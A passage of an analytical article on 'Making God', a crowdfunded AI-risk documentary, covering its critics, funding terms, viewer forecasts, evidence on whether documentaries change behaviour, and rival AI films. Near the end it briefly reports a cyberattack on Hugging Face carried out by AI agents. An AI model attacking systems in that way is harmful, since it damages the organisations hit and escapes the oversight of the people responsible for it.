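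Trazzi's doubts about the interviewees mattered more, because a bigger budget would not resolve them. He argued that a documentary with the reach of "The Social Dilemma" needs very famous people or exclusive material, such as whistleblowers from AI companies. Hinton and Bengio were eminent but no longer insiders, and Hinton had already made similar arguments in many long interviews. Trazzi found Marcus too contrarian, doubted that Bengio was a strong speaker, and noted that MacAskill was not an AI specialist. Kokotajlo, whom the pair hoped to film, had already told his story on a dozen podcasts.

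He also questioned Chan Loui's appeal to audiences. Axiotes had credited her with "millions of views" for three appearances on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Trazzi found one to two thousand views for each, compared with at least 35,000 for other episodes he looked at. Views on one platform leave out people who listen elsewhere, but the gap is too large to ignore in a request for funding.

Narouei replied that most of the public had not seen much of Hinton or Bengio, and that existing interviews with them were rarely both engaging and clear. This is a fair answer for the audience he has in mind, since someone who knows only ChatGPT is unlikely to have watched a two-hour interview with Hinton. The answer is less likely to persuade a streaming service, which will want something its rivals do not have. Fry is well known to British viewers who have no interest in AI, so he partly meets Trazzi's demand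 for famous people. Axiotes and Narouei have not publicly named a whistleblower or a current employee of an AI company.

Trazzi could not see an original story connecting the interviews either. The theme of "people power" at least partly answers this, because it gives the film its own question and a reason to put actors and leafleters beside computer scientists, though we can't judge whether it works until the film is finished. He worried, too, that a documentary involving the technology critic Tristan Harris would overshadow this one. A film featuring Harris has since reached Netflix, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026).

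Finally, he asked what would happen to the proceeds of a sale. Donors had paid for much of the early filming, but only investors would share the revenue. Narouei said the pair had invited large donors to become investors on the same terms as other investors, with a minimum of $10,000. Other donors would keep their credit and receive reports on the film's impact. Investors would recover their money first and then take a share of any further income.

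Not everyone will think the final terms fair, because people who gave less than $10,000 took the earliest risk and cannot profit from it. But they gave to a charitable project, and nobody had promised them a return. The pair have not published how many donors converted, or how much of the $1.6 million came from investors.

### Where the film stood in late 2026

By late November 2026, the film was in its final stages and Axiotes had submitted it to several major festivals for 2027. He expected to finish it in early 2027, though in July he had hoped to finish by the end of 2026. The end of 2026 was also his target for picture lock, when the edit is final and only sound, colour and similar work remain.

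Axiotes has not announced a sale. When a prospective donor asked how likely a major streaming service was to buy the film, he said he could not give "an honest number" because so much depended on the finished film and which festivals accepted it. He would not discuss buyers in public, but said he was growing more confident. He had no up-to-date trailer, since a streaming service would want to make its own.

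In March the pair named the documentary festivals IDFA, Hot Docs and Sheffield DocFest as targets, with Sundance 2027 as their "headline ambition". By early December there was no public sign that any festival had selected the film. Sundance had announced one part of its programme (Finck, 2026, *2027 Sundance Film Festival Announces New Frontier Program*), but those 11 places were for multidisciplinary projects, so the list is little guide to the chances of a conventional documentary.

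Donations now go to Tail End Films, which is raising money to keep operating into 2027. Axiotes lists "Making God doesn't sell" among the risks in its funding proposal, and says he has designed the company's next two projects to go ahead either way. In March he expected them to be a fictional feature and perhaps a three-part documentary series. He wanted them ready before he negotiated a sale of Making God, because buyers sometimes agree to take a second film along with the first.

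## Could a documentary like this change how AI is developed?

It could, but only if several uncertain things happen in sequence. Axiotes and Narouei set out their theory of impact in their first appeal on Manifund. In it, a major festival would select the film, which would help them sell it to a streaming service. Millions of people would then watch it and learn about the race to AGI, and some would protest, join a movement or contact their legislators. This would create "an informed constituency" for responsible AI policy in time for important decisions. In April 2025, the pair expected those decisions within two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030.

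Axiotes believed in the middle of this chain before the film existed. In the forum comment asking for more startling content about AI, he said it was needed "if we want to 'scare people'" and make more of them aware of the issue. He put "scare people" in quotation marks himself, which suggests he wasn't entirely comfortable with the phrase.

### How many people might watch?

The pair estimate that festivals such as Sundance, SXSW and Toronto accept 1–3% of submissions. A film submitted to three such festivals would have a 3–9% chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions were independent. Their odds are probably better than that, because many submissions are amateur films and their co-producer has experience selling to Netflix. A film can also find a buyer before it reaches a festival. Focus Features bought "The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist", the closest comparison to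 "Making God", more than a year before its premiere at Sundance in January 2026.

The pair gave three forecasts for a film that reaches a big streaming service: 8 million viewers, 15 million, or at least 25 million. These are 4%, 7.5% and 12.5% of the 200 million subscribers they assumed for Netflix, Amazon Prime and Apple TV+ together. They said they based the forecasts on comparable documentaries but did not name any. The subscriber figure was too low, since Netflix alone had passed 300 million by the end of 2024.

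Netflix's weekly charts give a better idea of scale. A true-crime documentary, "The Widower", had 11.6 million views in its first week, according to The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). Netflix calculates views by dividing hours watched by running time, so they are not a count of people, but a hit can evidently pass the lowest forecast within days. "The AI Doc" reached Netflix on 15 September 2026. It must have had fewer than 9.7 million views that week, since The Futon Critic reported that figure for the most-watched English-language film. The pair call 8 million their "conservative" forecast, but it already assumes a sale and a fairly successful release.

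The table shows the costs the forecasts imply, based on the $1.6 million the pair had raised or secured by March 2026. The 10% and 40% chances of a sale are illustrative assumptions, not estimates by anyone involved.

| Forecast | Viewers if sold | Cost per viewer if sold | Expected viewers at a 10% chance of sale | Expected viewers at a 40% chance of sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 8 million | 20 cents | 0.8 million ($2.00 each) | 3.2 million (50 cents each) |
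| Moderate | 15 million | 11 cents | 1.5 million ($1.07 each) | 6 million (27 cents each) |
| Optimistic | 25 million | 6 cents | 2.5 million (64 cents each) | 10 million (16 cents each) |

The chance of a sale matters more here than the choice between similar forecasts, but nobody knows what that chance is. Axiotes said in November 2026 that he could not give an honest estimate.

The table is too harsh because it leaves out any money that a sale would return to investors and counts an unsold film as having no viewers, though the pair could put it on YouTube. "The Thinking Game", a documentary about Google DeepMind and its chief executive, was nearing 300 million views there within months of its arrival, according to Cohen (2026), in *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab*. A YouTube view can be much shorter than a full viewing, and few films get anything like that many. Still, "The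 Thinking Game" may be the most widely seen film about the race so far, and its director made it at the invitation of a leading company.

### Do documentaries change what people do?

Axiotes and Narouei named "An Inconvenient Truth", "Blackfish", "Seaspiracy" and "The Social Dilemma" as their models. The most useful research is on the first, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, found that watching it had all three effects in her title. But people who said they were willing to act had not necessarily done so a month later.

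*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) measured behaviour directly through purchases of carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments to cancel out one's own emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a place that showed it, relative to areas further away. A year later there was little evidence that the same people had bought offsets again. The film therefore changed behaviour, but apparently not for long, and buying an offset is easier than campaigning for a law. The US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, but it failed in the Senate.

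"Blackfish", a 2013 film about captive killer whales at the SeaWorld parks, is the best precedent for a documentary changing the law. A California legislator proposed a ban on killer whale shows the next year. The bill stalled, but SeaWorld admitted that publicity around the bill had hurt attendance, and its shares fell by about a third in a day. In 2016 the company stopped breeding the whales, and California outlawed both breeding and shows. Animal rights groups had been campaigning for years, so the film wasn't the only cause, but it clearly helped.

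AI companies would be harder to influence. Families could punish SeaWorld by going somewhere else, but someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription will probably switch to a rival, which does nothing to slow the race. California could also set the rules for SeaWorld's San Diego park by itself, whereas no single government controls every company building advanced AI. Streaming viewers are spread across the world, so even 8 million of them might include only a few thousand in any one constituency, and Netflix does not operate in China.

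"The Social Dilemma" (2020) is a less useful guide. It had a very large audience, but its influence on politicians is hard to separate from that of Frances Haugen, the whistleblower who released internal Facebook documents a year later.

Narouei's campaign film about deepfakes gives a rough idea of how many viewers might write to a politician. Its makers credit it with more than 3,000 letters to MPs and 32 million "views/engagements", or about one letter for every 10,000 views. At that rate, 8 million viewers would send about 800 letters and 25 million would send about 2,500. People who choose to watch a whole feature are presumably more committed than those who scroll past a clip, so the true rate could be several times higher. It would also depend on whether the film gave viewers something specific to ask for. British viewers could ask their MPs to support a bill to ban superintelligence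 that is now before Parliament and did not exist when Axiotes and Narouei began filming.

The pair plan to measure the film's impact through viewing figures, surveys of viewers before and after the film, citations in the media and in policy debates, and opinion polls on AI regulation. The surveys could show whether viewers learned anything. The polls will be much harder to interpret, because events such as the attack on Hugging Face also affect public opinion. A more convincing test would be to invite a random half of a large group to watch the film, and then ask everyone several months later whether they had contacted a legislator.

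### Does the public need persuading?

Warnings about AI can change what people think, at least briefly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which more than 10,000 people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present harms, which still worried them much more. Watching a film is a much stronger experience than reading a headline, so a documentary might have a larger effect.

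But concern is already widespread. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, one of the film's interviewees, wrote on Manifund that the public "already don't want to take the massive risks" that AI companies are taking. She meant this as a reason to support the film, since people who dislike a risk still need to learn that someone is taking it. But if most people are already worried and legislators have still done little, more worry may not help unless AI becomes important enough to change how people vote.

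A few of the film's supporters suggested other ways to reach people. One small donor told the pair that a fictional film or television show would have more effect than a documentary because "storytelling moves people more than facts alone". Axiotes plans to make a fictional feature next, so he apparently sees some merit in this.

### Can a film with a cause be honest?

Caleb, the grant-maker who had criticised earlier campaigns by the pair's former employers, thought a good documentary about AI risk could be very valuable and a misleading one mildly harmful. He said that "it's easy to be misleading", and that a significant fraction of the AI safety community's public communication had been. He was particularly worried about films that treat deepfakes and global catastrophic risks as the same kind of problem. He thought the benefits of AI often dwarf its smaller harms, so an honest film should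 mention the benefits and make clear how much the harms differ in scale.

Another commenter, Oscar, was more willing to use concern about deepfakes to build a broad coalition, although deepfakes were a tiny fraction of what he cared about. Caleb did not object to coalitions or to including smaller risks, but he wanted campaigners to be open about their motives. He also praised the two men's drive and said that some donors should be very excited and others much more doubtful. His overall verdict was "probably pretty promising".

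Axiotes called the comments fair and said he and Caleb probably agreed more than Caleb thought. He mainly answered by promising to keep the risks separate, while linking the threat to jobs with the threat of bioweapons.

That link is legitimate, because both dangers come from systems that can do a wide range of skilled work. But the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that many viewers will still care most about the nearer threat. Even an accurate film could therefore lead them to ask their legislators for retraining schemes or limits on automation, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

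"Seaspiracy" (2021), one of the pair's models, repeated a forecast that the oceans would be practically empty by 2048. The forecast came from a 2006 study whose lead author had since questioned using it that way, and some interviewees complained that the film had taken their words out of context. The film was still a success on Netflix, and one of the largest early donors to "Making God" said he would love to see something like it about AI. A streaming service may well reward the kind of exaggeration that Caleb feared.

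Filmmakers, like campaigning journalists, can investigate a question honestly and still want people to act on the answer. But the pair's hope that viewers will protest could influence what they keep in the edit, especially now that the film's emphasis has changed. They could reduce that risk by telling viewers who paid for the film and by having someone who believes the best case against their view present it.

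Austin Chen thinks better of the AI companies than the filmmakers do, so he would be a good judge of whether the pair had succeeded. He approved the project for Manifund despite "some values dissonance", because Manifund tries to be neutral between viewpoints and because their approach seemed "tactical and reasonable" to him after he met them. If someone with his opinions thought the finished film had treated those opinions fairly, that would be better evidence of its honesty than praise from people who already want a pause.

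Critics who appear in a documentary may still feel that it treated them unfairly. Emily Bender, a linguist who thinks companies and campaigners both exaggerate what AI can do, agreed to appear in "The AI Doc" because she believed its director wanted to inform his audience. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, called the film "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". They preferred "Ghost in the Machine", a film from the same Sundance festival that places AI in the history of eugenics, and said it left viewers better informed. Their complaint would also apply to "Making God" if it presented fear of superintelligence and excitement about it as the only serious positions.

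### What can it add to the films that already exist?

In April 2025, Axiotes and Narouei described their project as neglected because most documentaries about AI assumed too much knowledge, but that argument is much weaker now.

"The AI Doc" follows its co-director, Daniel Roher, as he prepares to become a father and asks experts what kind of world his child will live in. Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*, reports that Roher interviewed Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk turned him down. The film also features Yoshua Bengio, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and Connor Leahy, Axiotes's former boss at Conjecture. It therefore has much of the access that Trazzi thought "Making God" lacked.

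Most critics liked "The AI Doc", and Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews as positive, but few people saw it in cinemas. According to The Numbers, it took $646,020 on its opening weekend in 786 American cinemas and $1,271,825 in two weeks. At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is just over 100,000 people over the two weeks, and about 70 per cinema on the first weekend. Axiotes and Narouei said in March 2026 that they wanted a cinema release too, and expected some of their income to come from it. "The AI Doc" had an Oscar-winning director and a major distributor, yet its American ticket sales would not have covered the budget of "Making God" even if cinemas had kept none of the money.

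Supporters of *The AI Doc* (2026) have nearly the same theory of impact. The Center for Humane Technology, whose founders appear in the film, hopes to create "massive public pressure that shifts culture, law, and incentives". Co-founder Tristan Harris told Democracy Now! that the race will change once people fear a loss for everyone more than they fear losing to a rival. That is a plausible account of what would have to happen, but the people who most need to feel that fear run companies and governments, and many of them already know the arguments. Amodei tells Roher in the film that "this train isn't going to stop".

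To help viewers act on what they have seen, the Center for Humane Technology's page for *The AI Doc* offers a discussion guide, policy proposals and a movement to join. The first budget for "Making God" had no money for anything like this. The effect of "An Inconvenient Truth" on carbon offset purchases faded quickly, so a campaign that reaches viewers in the days after they watch might be worth more than another expensive interview.

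Other films deal with some of the same subjects. "AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About", directed by Nick Holt, premiered at the Tribeca festival in June 2026. Creamer (2026), in *BTS*, published in the trade magazine Televisual, explained that it examines the origins and dangers of AI. Weitzman (2026), in *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review* for TheWrap, found it enlightening and "anxiety-provoking", and thought the people who built AI might be scarier than the technology. The film opens with Geoffrey Hinton, who is also one of the best-known names in "Making God".

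"Machine God" has a similar title but a different audience. Its makers, who include the physicist Steve Hsu, want "elites and people in power" to understand existential risk and not only job losses. By August 2026 they had finished filming and submitted a rough cut to Sundance and SXSW, according to their page on Manifund. They have interviewed Elmore and Roman Yampolskiy, whom Axiotes and Narouei also list. Chen doubted that a film built on interviews would appeal widely, and worried that "The AI Doc" might already have covered much of it, but he thought it was worth having "many shots on goal". Because "Machine God" tries to reach decision-makers directly, while "Making God" tries to reach them through the public, it would need far fewer viewers to succeed if they were decision-makers.

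Netflix can also make its own films quickly. In October it scheduled "AI Gone Wild", a 27-minute reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack, for release about three months after the attack. The film includes interviews with Hugging Face's chief executive, a METR researcher and Kokotajlo, according to *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026). Axiotes and Narouei had planned to finish the main filming for "Making God" in May, two months before the attack. Unless they have filmed more since, audiences in 2027 may notice that their film leaves it out.

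Other AI documentaries could help Axiotes and Narouei a little, since a streaming service that has seen people watch one may want another. But it is more likely to ask what is new about "Making God". Their best answer is "people power". "The AI Doc" takes a worried father to meet experts and executives, and "Machine God" addresses the elite. Axiotes and Narouei have also filmed campaigners and at least ten members of the public, and those scenes could show viewers people like themselves trying to influence AI.
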